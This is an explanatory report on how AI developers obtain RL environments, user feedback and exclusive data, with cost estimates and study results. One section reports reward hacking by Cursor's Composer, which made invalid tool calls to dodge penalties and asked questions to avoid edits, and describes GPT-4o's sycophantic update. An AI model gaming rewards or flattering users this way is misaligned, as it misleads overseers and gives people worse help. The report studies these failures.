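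Programming meets this condition, since a thousand agents can work on a thousand copies of the same repository. They could not all try the same purchase on Amazon's live site, because Amazon would detect and block them. Barber and Denain note that Amazon already blocks most AI agents and has sued the search company Perplexity over its shopping tool. A developer can build a replica of the site, but Patel considers this slow and labour-intensive, at least until models can write accurate replicas themselves. DeepSeek's automated pipeline is a step towards that, though it starts from software projects, which are the easiest case.

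Other kinds of work cannot be simulated at all. A lawsuit, an election campaign or a new business may take years to produce a result, and nobody can rerun it a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision mattered. People can learn from such experience because they need far fewer examples than current training methods do. Patel therefore thinks models will have to acquire these skills through better methods of learning on the job or by transferring what they learn from the simulated tasks.

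If he is right, simulated tasks multiply the effect of compute most in fields whose conditions a developer can copy cheaply. Two developers with equal chips and equally skilled engineers could build similar programming environments, but their environments may differ much more in fields where an accurate copy depends on inside knowledge.

### How much is a good task worth?

In August 2025, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimated how much compute a developer spends on a single task. They work at Mechanize, a company that builds environments. They assume that a rollout produces 500,000 tokens, that a group contains 64 rollouts, and that computing a million tokens costs $15, which was the price that xAI charged customers for output from its Grok 4 model:

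500,000 × 64 × $15 ÷ 1,000,000 = $480 per task per run

Developers use a task several times in research and production, and five uses cost $2,400 in compute. Erdil and colleagues argue that saving money on the task itself makes little sense when the compute is so expensive. A developer that pays $100 for a poor task may waste the $2,400 spent on running it.

The estimate depends heavily on rollout length. The 500,000-token figure was a forecast for a year later. The forecasters' own experience at the time was about 100,000 tokens, which gives only $96 per run and $480 over five runs. Grok 4's price also overstates the cost unless xAI could have sold the same computing capacity to customers, but the calculation leaves out the compute for updating the weights.

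An invented example shows when the argument holds. Suppose one supplier charges $100 per task and half of its tasks work properly, while another charges $1,000 and nine-tenths work. If the developer spends the full $2,400 of compute on each task, every working task costs $5,000 in total from the cheap supplier and about $3,800 from the expensive one. With $480 of compute per task, the cheap supplier costs less, at $1,160 against about $1,640. It also costs less at the higher compute cost if the developer can recognise a bad task after one $480 run and drop it, at $3,080 against about $3,560.

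A task that the model always fails is easy to spot. A task with a weak grader is harder to spot, because the model can raise its score by cheating, and the rising score looks like progress. The case for expensive tasks is therefore strongest where cheating is hard to detect.

Actual prices are somewhat lower than the argument implies. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that most tasks cost $200 to $2,000, while a few complex software tasks cost as much as $20,000. The environment can add to these costs. A copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a high-quality replica of Slack, the workplace messaging service, costs around $300,000. Spread over 300 tasks, these would add about $67 and $1,000 per task, respectively.

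These prices fit the idea that developers pay more for good tasks when compute is expensive, but they do not confirm it. Barber and Denain cite Mechanize's $2,400 figure rather than an independent estimate, and much of their price evidence comes from people who sell environments and who, like Mechanize, have an interest in high prices.

Erdil and colleagues also predicted that developers would move away from tasks generated by programs, but the evidence is mixed. DeepSeek was still putting considerable effort into automatic task construction in September 2026. Zeng and colleagues compared their generated problems with DeepMath-103K, a respected collection of about 103,000 maths problems that took roughly $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to make. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same way on each set, and the generated problems led to an average score about 2 percentage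 points higher on six reasoning benchmarks. But skilled people had designed the environments, so the result is stronger evidence for putting effort into the generator than for using cheap tasks in general.

### What happens when compute grows but the tasks stay the same?

Studies of pretraining usually describe improvement with a line that keeps rising as compute grows. RL on a fixed set of tasks behaves differently. In more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments, Khatri and colleagues found that the average pass rate on held-out maths problems follows an S-shaped curve:

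R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

Here C is the compute spent on RL, R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For one run, the team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly predicted the results up to 100,000.

When two recipes have different ceilings, the compute multiplier between them depends on the target pass rate. Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 30% and has a ceiling of 50% with the old recipe and 60% with a new one, while C_mid is the same and B is 2 for both. The old recipe needs 1.7 times as much compute as the new one to reach 45%, and 3.3 times as much to reach 49%. The old recipe can't reach 50% with any amount of compute, so there is no finite multiplier for targets at or above that rate.

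The team kept the training data fixed at about 53,000 maths problems, so their curves do not show how far new environments would raise the ceiling. The choice among existing tasks can matter, since dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling of a basic recipe. In a later comparison, undoing any one of the full recipe's improvements usually left the ceiling about the same and mostly reduced efficiency.

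Cheng and colleagues varied the number of problems. With 6,000 maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter model benefited from larger groups up to 512 rollouts. With 500 problems, the best group size was 256, and increasing it to 512 led to overfitting and a lower score on new problems. A developer with too few tasks can therefore spend more compute and get a worse model.

### More tasks or more kinds of task?

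Adding more problems of the same kind soon stops helping. Sancaktar and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 25,000 and then on 81,000 real programming problems. Performance levelled off early in both cases, and the larger set helped only a little more. Combining the 25,000 real problems with 20,000 synthetic ones gave better results on most programming measures than using the 81,000 real problems, with the same total amount of training. The synthetic problems had a different format and drew on more varied code.

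The team then tested variety more directly. One model trained on 20,000 problems from a single environment, in which it had to write a function that fits given examples. Another trained on 5,000 problems from each of four environments: writing functions, predicting a function's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and finding an input that makes a test fail. The second model did significantly better on maths, which neither had practised. On programming, it was slightly less likely to succeed on the first try but more likely to succeed at least once in ten tries.

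Zeng and colleagues tested a wider range of environment counts. They trained four models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, keeping everything else the same. All four models did better on 50 held-out environments with each increase in the number of training environments. A single environment can generate an unlimited number of problems, so the gain must come from variety. However, the held-out environments are puzzles and algorithmic problems from the same suite, so they probably favour this kind of training.

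A second experiment used ordinary benchmarks and started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU-hours of RL on about 136,000 problems. Training on all 400 of Zeng's environments raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points in about 1,100 GPU-hours. Further training on the old problems raised it by only 0.49 points in 3,600 GPU-hours. The old problems produced a smaller gain with about 3.3 times the compute, so 3.3 is a lower limit for the multiplier. The comparison favours the new environments, though, because the model had already learned most of what it could from the old problems. It also does not separate the effect of variety from that of adjustable difficulty.

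Evidence for agents that use software tools is less clear. *EnvFactory* (2026) applies the same fine-tuning and RL procedure to 50, 75 and 85 environments and reports a larger gain from the first increase than from the second. It describes this as diminishing returns, but the first increase added 25 environments and the second only 10. With 85 carefully verified environments and 2,575 tasks, *EnvFactory* also scored higher on one test of tool use than rival methods that used many more environments, which suggests that quality can make up for quantity.

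*Agent-World* (2026) built 1,978 environments with 19,822 tools and kept a task only if an agent could solve it in at least two of five attempts. Its 8-billion-parameter model scored 8.9% on MCP-Mark, a difficult test of tool use, while a general model with 235 billion parameters scored 5.8%. The smaller model had also been trained on 40,000 example rollouts from a version of Doubao-Seed-1.8, a much stronger model, so an unknown part of the gain came from distillation.

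Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Developers of larger open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, also report gains but seldom isolate the cause. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), RL on synthetic agent tasks alone substantially improved the fine-tuned starting model on three agent benchmarks. The tasks were hard enough to be useful, since an earlier DeepSeek model solved 12% of a sample of 50 and the best commercial model solved 62%. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an automated system that turns snapshots of code repositories into environments. It succeeds with 70% of them and can run more than 10,000 environments at once. That many tasks are of little use to a developer that lacks the compute for the rollouts. One founder told Barber and Denain that developers behind the frontier often use environments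 to collect examples for fine-tuning instead, because large-scale RL is hard to set up.

### How far do the gains transfer?

An advantage in environments matters more if practice in one field also improves others. Within a single environment, skills carry over well. In *PhantomEnvironments* (2026), models practised searching for information in a fictional world, so that they could not rely on facts from pretraining. They did equally well in other fictional worlds of the same size that shared no facts with the first, which shows that they had learned how to search and had not just memorised the answers.

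Transfer between different environments is much weaker. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model in one of five environments and tested it in all of them. The table gives the changes in score, in percentage points:

| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other four | Worst change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
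| WebShop (online shopping) | +57.9 | +4.8 | −2.4 |
| SearchQA (questions with a search engine) | +14.9 | +5.9 | −9.8 |
| TextCraft (making items in a game) | +47.3 | +6.7 | +1.0 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +65.4 | +3.1 | −1.6 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | +21.8 | −3.2 | −18.3 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environment where it trained and 3 points in other environments. Training in the grid world cut its shopping score from 28.6% to 10.3%, but training only on the easier shopping tasks raised its score on the harder ones by 60 points. Transfer was weaker when the new environment required different background knowledge or had different observations and commands. Some of the large gains in the training environment may therefore come from learning its interface.

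*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) similarly reports that RL greatly improves performance in the training domain but often lowers it in unfamiliar ones. Training on simulated science experiments preserved other abilities best, followed closely by Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The paper links these differences to how much planning each domain requires.

Xiaomi's results are more encouraging. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* says that large-scale RL on programming tasks also improved other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. This may be consistent with the smaller studies, because Xiaomi's programming tasks come from many repositories in eight languages, whereas Xi and colleagues trained in one narrow environment at a time. When they mixed several, the model's overall results were more balanced. Programming may also be an unusually good source of general skills, because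 it involves planning, testing and correcting mistakes. But Xiaomi is describing its own model and has reason to publish the benchmarks that improved.

Patel considers it an open question whether training on thousands of simulated tasks will ever produce the judgement needed to run a company or win an election. The narrower evidence is more useful for comparing today's developers. A developer with exclusive environments for tax software would probably gain a clear lead in tax work and a small one elsewhere. A broad lead would require a large and varied collection of environments and enough compute to use them.

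## What does feedback from users add?

RL environments imitate the software and people that a model will deal with after release. A developer with a popular product can also train a model on its interactions with real users. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, does this with its programming agent, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in a March 2026 company post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, that a programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer.

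### Three uses of logs

User interaction logs are useful even if nobody trains on them, because they show developers what people want done. Suppose a tenth of the requests to a coding assistant concern database migrations, and users abandon half of those sessions. The developer then knows which skill to work on and can buy or build training data for it.

Logs can also supply realistic tasks. The developer has the current model answer a logged request, then grades the new answer with a test or another model, without using the user's opinion of the original answer.

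Finally, a user's reaction can serve directly as the reward, replacing the grader. Most published research is about this use, which works best with a live product.

Some feedback is explicit, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Asking for it interrupts people, so developers also look for implicit signals, like whether the user keeps an edit, complains or repeats a request. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27% of the messages corrected or refined an earlier request, 5% repeated a request without adding anything, and 1% expressed satisfaction. The rest opened a conversation or moved on to something new. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages corrected or refined an earlier request.

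Implicit signals are plentiful but ambiguous. A programmer may delete a correct suggestion because her plans have changed, or keep a faulty one because she hasn't noticed the fault.

### Cursor Tab: learning when to make a suggestion

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer presses the Tab key to accept. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that the model handles over 400 million requests a day. Too many wrong suggestions are distracting, and sometimes the code so far doesn't contain enough information to predict the next edit. One remedy is a separate filter, like the one the programmer Parth Thakkar found in GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, in 2022. Copilot scored each situation on 11 features and showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Cursor instead trained Tab itself to hold back weak suggestions.

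In Jain's simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A model that maximises its reward will therefore show only suggestions with a better than 25% chance of acceptance. To set a different threshold t, the developer would use a reward of 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. The reward that Cursor uses also depends on the size of a suggestion and on jumps to other parts of the code.

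The training method estimates how a small change in the weights would alter the average reward. That estimate is correct only if the data is on-policy, meaning that the suggestions come from the model being updated. Each update changes which suggestions the model makes, so the old logs come from a slightly different model and contain no reactions to suggestions that the old version would never have shown. Cursor therefore has to keep putting new versions in front of users. In 2025, releasing a version and collecting the data for the next update took 1.5 to 2 hours. A competitor could not use a copy of last year's logs to train a model this way.

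The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), assuming that programmers worked as much as before. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, for example, users would have accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 75. The new model would make 79 suggestions, of which users would accept about 25 and reject 54. Programmers were interrupted less often, but the model may not have become any better at writing code.

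### Composer: a new version every five hours

Composer does longer jobs than Tab, such as reading files, running commands and editing several parts of a program. Each training cycle starts with billions of tokens from sessions with the current version. Cursor converts the users' reactions into rewards, updates the weights, and runs its own tests to check that nothing has become significantly worse before releasing the new version. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data almost entirely on-policy.

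Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. The rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3%.

This kind of training saves compute because the rollouts are responses that Cursor has to generate for its customers anyway, but it learns less from each of them. In Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, Cursor's research lead for Composer 2, calls training on live users "pretty inefficient", partly because chips stand idle for a long time in each cycle. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for the training, adds that a simulated task allows 16 or 128 attempts at the same prompt, while a user provides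 only one. The system can't compare that attempt with others, so it gets a less precise signal. Bad attempts also do more harm, because they annoy customers.

Cassano also points out that user feedback cannot create a good model from scratch, since people won't use a bad one. Composer 2 started from Kimi 2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters. Cursor trained it further on a very large amount of code and then ran large-scale RL in simulated environments. So most of its ability comes from compute that Cursor or Kimi's developer used before live feedback began. Neither company says how much simulated RL would match the improvement from a cycle of live feedback, so we can't calculate a compute multiplier.

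### What a product test can show

A well-run A/B test is good evidence that a new version caused a change in the product, but much weaker evidence that the model is more capable in general. Composer's results come from people doing their own work in one editor, and the measures are close to what Cursor rewards in training. A model could improve on those measures by adapting to this editor's tools or its users' habits, neither of which would help it elsewhere.

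The measures can also affect each other. People may complain less because responses arrive sooner, even if the code is no better. Jackson and colleagues give no baseline rates, sample sizes or error margins, and Cursor chose which results to publish. To show a gain in general capability, Cursor would have to run independent benchmarks on the versions from before and after the training, and on a control version trained with the same amount of compute in simulated environments.

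### When users reward the wrong thing

Live training gives a model new opportunities for reward hacking. Cursor originally discarded sessions in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded session could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

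The second hack was subtler. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Asking for clarification is often sensible, but the reward didn't limit how often Composer could do it, and the share of sessions with edits fell sharply. Cursor caught the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live users also make it harder for an agent to keep cheating. When it cheats, a simulated grader records a higher score, but people trying to get work done notice that the agent is useless. This protects only against faults that users dislike.

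In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, agreed with bad ideas and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company explained in a May post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the update combined several changes, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Users evidently didn't dislike the flattery enough for their ratings to prevent it.

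OpenAI had run an A/B test before the release, and users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. OpenAI did not publish a separate estimate of how much the ratings contributed, but the episode shows that a model can do better in a product test while giving worse advice.

Some users reward bad behaviour on purpose. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examined chat logs from a site for comparing models and found people praising a model to encourage it to continue with harmful requests. The prompts that drew positive feedback were also slightly more toxic on average than random ones.

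### How much do models learn from the feedback itself?

Turning conversations into training data introduces errors at several points. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message in 108 conversations, then used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to find the feedback. The model found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. Even genuine feedback may apply to only one person. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first answer was not necessarily wrong. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, used a language model to check for this, and it classified 47.9% of the feedback as relevant to everyone asking the same question.

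Findings since 2025 differ on how useful the remaining feedback is. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write replacements for answers that users had criticised, either with the criticism in view or from the original request alone. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the replacements. With WildChat data, using the criticism raised one model's score on a set of short questions from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10. On WildBench, a set of longer and harder requests, it lowered the same model's score from 28.0 to 23.4 and the other model's from 51.7 to 31.8. This may be because WildBench requests are already clear, and training a model to guess at unstated wishes makes it follow clear instructions less closely.

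Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran a more informative comparison. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on requests from WildChat in four ways. Two used rewritten answers, one with access to the user's feedback and one without. The other two used a reward model, which is a model trained to score answers, one with a summary of the user's preferences and one without. The table gives win rates or scores in per cent. For the first column, a language model judged answers from the point of view of real WildChat users.

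| Training | Fit to real users | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| General reward model | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward model with user's preferences | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

On the two standard benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, information about the user's reactions or preferences added about a point at most. Nearly all of the improvement came from training on users' requests, with grades or better answers from another source. The information added more, 3 to 6 points, on how well answers suited particular users. So logs may be more useful as a source of tasks than as a reward, at least for general ability. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on invented requests, so it doesn't measure how much the realism of the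 tasks mattered.

Jin and colleagues improved the fit to real users by 23.4 points when they used a reward model to remove the poor rewrites, but by only 2.5 points when they used the rewrites unfiltered.

Other researchers have looked for a way to learn from a single conversation without a reward model. In an example from Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model says yes and adds a needless explanation, and the user complains. The method shows the model its original prompt again, this time with the complaint attached, and calculates how likely each token of the first answer would now be:

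advantage of a token = log (probability with the complaint ÷ probability without it)

The words of the explanation become less likely, so they get a negative advantage and training discourages them. Each token gets its own advantage, and the method needs only one rollout. If the user's next message is about something unrelated, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing from it.

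Training on 14,000 conversations that contained signs of feedback raised the scores of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B by only 0.8 to 2.6 points on five measures. With a random sample of the same size, the changes ranged from −0.6 to +1.4. The conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rather than the model being trained, so live data might work better. Training a smaller Qwen model simply to imitate the old logs cut its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, partly because the older models' answers were worse than its own.

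Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such studies underrate feedback because they use language models as judges. They inserted errors into good answers to 500 difficult requests and asked two models to improve the results. The stronger model fixed 86.3% of the answers without feedback and 95.6% with feedback that pointed to the error. The weaker model's rate rose from 42.7% to 77.9%. With real criticism from chat logs, the rates rose from 70% to 89% for the stronger model and from 26% to 53% for the weaker one. A strong language model then judged the pairs of answers from real conversations in which only the answer written with feedback had fixed the problem. It preferred that answer in just 34% of the stronger model's pairs and 54% of the weaker model's.

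If that is right, gains from feedback may be larger than the benchmark results suggest, and companies with live users have an advantage in measuring them. But the experiment tested corrections to single answers and did not train any model on them. For real conversations, "fixed" meant that another language model classified the new answer as addressing the criticism, and its classifications agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. The evidence from inserted errors is stronger, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues knew what was wrong there.

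### Unequal access to preference data

Chatbot Arena offers a rare look at how user feedback is divided between competing developers. On this public website, users enter a prompt and vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The votes determine rankings on a widely followed leaderboard, and the developers of the competing models can obtain some of the data.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers. It estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Several policies widened the gap. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons on its busiest day, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the small developer Reka. Companies that served their own models could collect every prompt those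 models received, but companies that relied on an outside host could often request only 20%. Some companies also tested many unreleased versions at once. Meta had 27 on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. When Cohere, where many of the paper's authors work, went from one test version to three, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

To measure what the data is worth, the team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, with 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data in the training mix and the same number of training steps. They then compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The win rate more than doubled, from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, the scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data brought no general improvement.

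This is the clearest published measurement of how access to preference data changes a model at equal training compute. It doesn't give a compute multiplier, because nobody tested how much more compute the model without Arena data would need to reach 49.9%. The advantage seems specific to the kinds of prompts and answers that are popular on the site.

Private testing has a second advantage, unrelated to training. Scores vary partly by luck, so a company can raise its published score by testing several versions and publishing only the best result. Cohere submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The size of the benefit is uncertain. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

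LMArena, the organisation that runs the site, publicly disputed the paper. It said that its policy on testing before release had been public since March 2024, that every developer was welcome to submit more models, and that the paper undercounted open models. It also objected that the 112% figure comes from ArenaHard, a fixed set of prompts with answers judged by a language model, not from human votes. This last objection is fair, although Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard results and the site's rankings. They also acknowledge an interest in the dispute, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard.

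### Does more feedback keep helping?

In the ArenaHard experiment, increasing Arena data from 0% to 30% of the fine-tuning data raised the win rate by 19.2 points, and increasing it from 30% to 70% added only 7.2. The fine-tuning used about 166,000 examples, so most of the gain came from the first 50,000 Arena examples. Three models are too few to establish a curve, and adding Arena data also meant removing other data.

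Statistics give a more general reason to expect diminishing returns. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Suppose users complain after 10% of responses, and a new version lowers that to 9.69%, a relative reduction of 3.13%, which is the figure Cursor reported. Each version then needs about 72,000 responses before the difference is twice its standard error. A service with a million responses a day could collect both sets in under four hours. A start-up with a thousand a day would need nearly five months, by which time its model would be out of date.

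More feedback therefore helps most until a company has enough to detect small improvements quickly. After that, more traffic is useful mainly for rare situations. A problem that affects one request in a million would come up 400 times a day for Cursor Tab, but only four times for a competitor with 1% of its traffic.

The variety of users matters as well as the amount of data. Jin and colleagues found that a model trained on conversations from 1,268 people did better than one trained on a similar amount of data from 10 people. More traffic also brings more repetition. Removing duplicates from the Arena prompts that Cohere received cut the total by 20% on average. But what people ask changes over time, so a company needs a continuing supply of new data even if it already has plenty. For example, the share of Arena prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

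### Is most deployment data going unused?

Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that developers are throwing away their most valuable data. He estimates that 30–50% of a developer's compute goes to serving users, which does almost nothing to improve the model. Yet deployment reveals a model's real mistakes and the unwritten knowledge of the organisations that use it. Kleine Buening and colleagues similarly say that developers typically discard user interactions, and Jain wrote in 2025 that most other companies trained on fixed datasets or paid people to label data.

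This is plausible for reward signals. Cursor presented its frequent retraining as unusual, and no other developer has published a comparable system in the same detail, though OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows that it was already using ChatGPT ratings as a reward. The claim is harder to assess for the other two uses because companies rarely disclose how they choose what to train on or where their tasks come from. Some data is also unavailable because customers have not agreed to its use in training.

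Unused data is not necessarily valuable with current methods. Tab needed a very large volume of simple reactions to learn when to make a suggestion. The knowledge Patel has in mind, such as how a particular company makes decisions, may appear in only a few conversations, which he acknowledges is too few for current training methods. Feedback on longer tasks may be easier to use, because Jackson and colleagues expect users to judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. They also expect this feedback to arrive less often, which would make it harder for a company with few users to collect enough.

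## Which data can be kept from rivals, and for how long?

A data advantage lasts only while competitors lack the same data or a good substitute. Ownership and secrecy can keep data exclusive, but if anyone can buy a licence, rivals can still get the data, even if it is expensive.

### Platforms, licences and chats

A developer can best keep data from rivals when it owns the service where people create it. Google, which owns YouTube, confirmed in June 2025 that it trains its Gemini and Veo models on some of the site's videos. YouTube's terms forbid other companies from scraping them. In the same month, the social network X, which had merged with the AI developer xAI, changed its developer terms to stop others from training large models on its posts. Competitors can't buy equal access to either site's data unless the owner agrees to sell it.

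Public videos and posts are still hard to guard because anyone can view them. The New York Times reported in 2024 that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. Private activity is easier to guard. In January 2026, SemiAnalysis pointed out that Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use Docs and Sheets, and that it doesn't need to build copies of these apps for RL because it owns the originals. Google has also limited how fast outsiders can scrape products such as Gmail, which makes them harder to copy. But SemiAnalysis thought Google had not yet trained Gemini on this user behaviour, and expected internal politics to slow the company down.

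A developer can get coding tasks in bulk without a special relationship with Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the largest site for hosting code. Anyone can use the openly licensed projects there. According to SemiAnalysis, SWE-rebench, a public set of programming tasks, began with 450,000 proposed changes to 30,000 such projects, which automated checks reduced to 21,336 usable tasks. DeepSeek extracted 24,667 tasks from GitHub for its V3.2 model.

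Publishers and forums usually sell access to more than one developer. In May 2025 The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon for uses including training, at a price the Wall Street Journal later reported as $20–25 million a year. The licence was not announced as exclusive. Reddit licensed its posts to both Google and OpenAI in 2024, and in June 2025 it sued Anthropic, accusing it of scraping the site without paying. Ten licences at Amazon's price would cost $200–250 million a year. That is little more than 1% of the $19 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026, according to Barber and Denain, but far more than most start-ups could pay. Such licences therefore put small developers at a disadvantage but give large ones little advantage over each other.

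An AI developer's terms of service determine which user chats it may use. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would train on conversations and coding sessions from its consumer plans unless the user opted out. For users who allow training, it also extended data storage from 30 days to five years. OpenAI also trains on consumer chats unless the user opts out. These defaults matter because many people never change them. Neither company trains on business customers' data by default, which excludes many of the conversations that contain the most professional work.

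These logs are exclusive in practice, since a developer has little reason to sell them to a competitor. Competitors can still get small samples. Users can publish their own conversations, as contributors to WildChat did, and a court can order a company to share data, as an American court did with some of Google's search data.

### Copyright and the cost of entry

Copyright law determines whether a developer can train on published work without a licence. In three rulings from 2025, American courts reached different conclusions for different kinds of work. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held in June that training a language model on books was fair use, so Anthropic needed no permission. It could also scan printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded millions of pirated books to build a permanent library, and Alsup held that this was not fair use. In September the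 company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case, about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books.

The ruling makes books cheap for a developer that acquires them lawfully. If buying and scanning a copy costs $30, half a million books would cost $15 million, or 1% of the settlement. At about 130,000 tokens per book, they would supply 65 billion tokens, only 0.3% of a 20-trillion-token pretraining run, although books are usually better edited than web pages.

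Two days after Alsup's decision, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but on narrower grounds. The authors had offered too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books, and Chhabria thought such training would be unlawful in many other cases.

In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, Ross had used summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a competing search tool. Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected its fair-use defence in February 2025, and Ross appealed. If other courts reason the same way, the owner of a specialised database can stop direct competitors from training on it, even where anyone may train on ordinary books.

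Trial-court decisions like these do not bind other judges, so a developer that trains without a licence has to allow for the cost of losing a lawsuit. A company that can absorb a $1.5 billion settlement can take that risk more easily than a new company can.

### Work records

Much professional work never appears on the public web, so developers and their suppliers buy records of it. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to produce training data, has looked for start-up founders or technology chiefs who could "authorize access to a substantial, production codebase", according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. Mercor wanted the code to test models and possibly train them. A few technology chiefs agreed, but Mercor did not disclose the contracts, so outsiders can't tell whether the code went to one client or several.

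Buying a whole company gives firmer control over its data. SemiAnalysis believed in January 2026 that buyers were acquiring defunct start-ups just to turn their private code into RL environments. Nobody else can get that code unless the new owner sells it or an earlier copy exists elsewhere.

It can also be unclear who owns work records. A contractor who supplies a financial model from an earlier job may be handing over her former employer's property. In April 2026 Mercor faced at least seven class actions within two weeks, according to Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, a Russian summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The plaintiffs claimed, among other things, that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and trained clients' models on material that might belong to other companies. Mercor called the accusations speculative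 and said it would contest them in court.

### What exclusivity costs

Developers can also pay a supplier to keep an environment from everyone else. SemiAnalysis reported in January 2026 that Anthropic was often the first customer of new environment companies and gave them exclusive contracts. Two founders of such companies independently told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs about four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one.

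The premium does not mean that an exclusive environment is four or five times as useful. Once a vendor has built an environment, another copy costs almost nothing to supply, so an exclusive sale gives up the revenue from every other buyer. If the non-exclusive price is p and the vendor expects n buyers, it will want

exclusive price ≥ n × p

The vendor's lost sales could explain the whole premium of four to five times if a typical environment had four or five likely buyers, which is roughly the number of large American developers.

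A developer that pays 5p for exclusive access to an environment, instead of p for non-exclusive access, must think exclusivity is worth at least 4p. Part of that value may come from keeping its plans secret, because its purchases show which skills it is working on.

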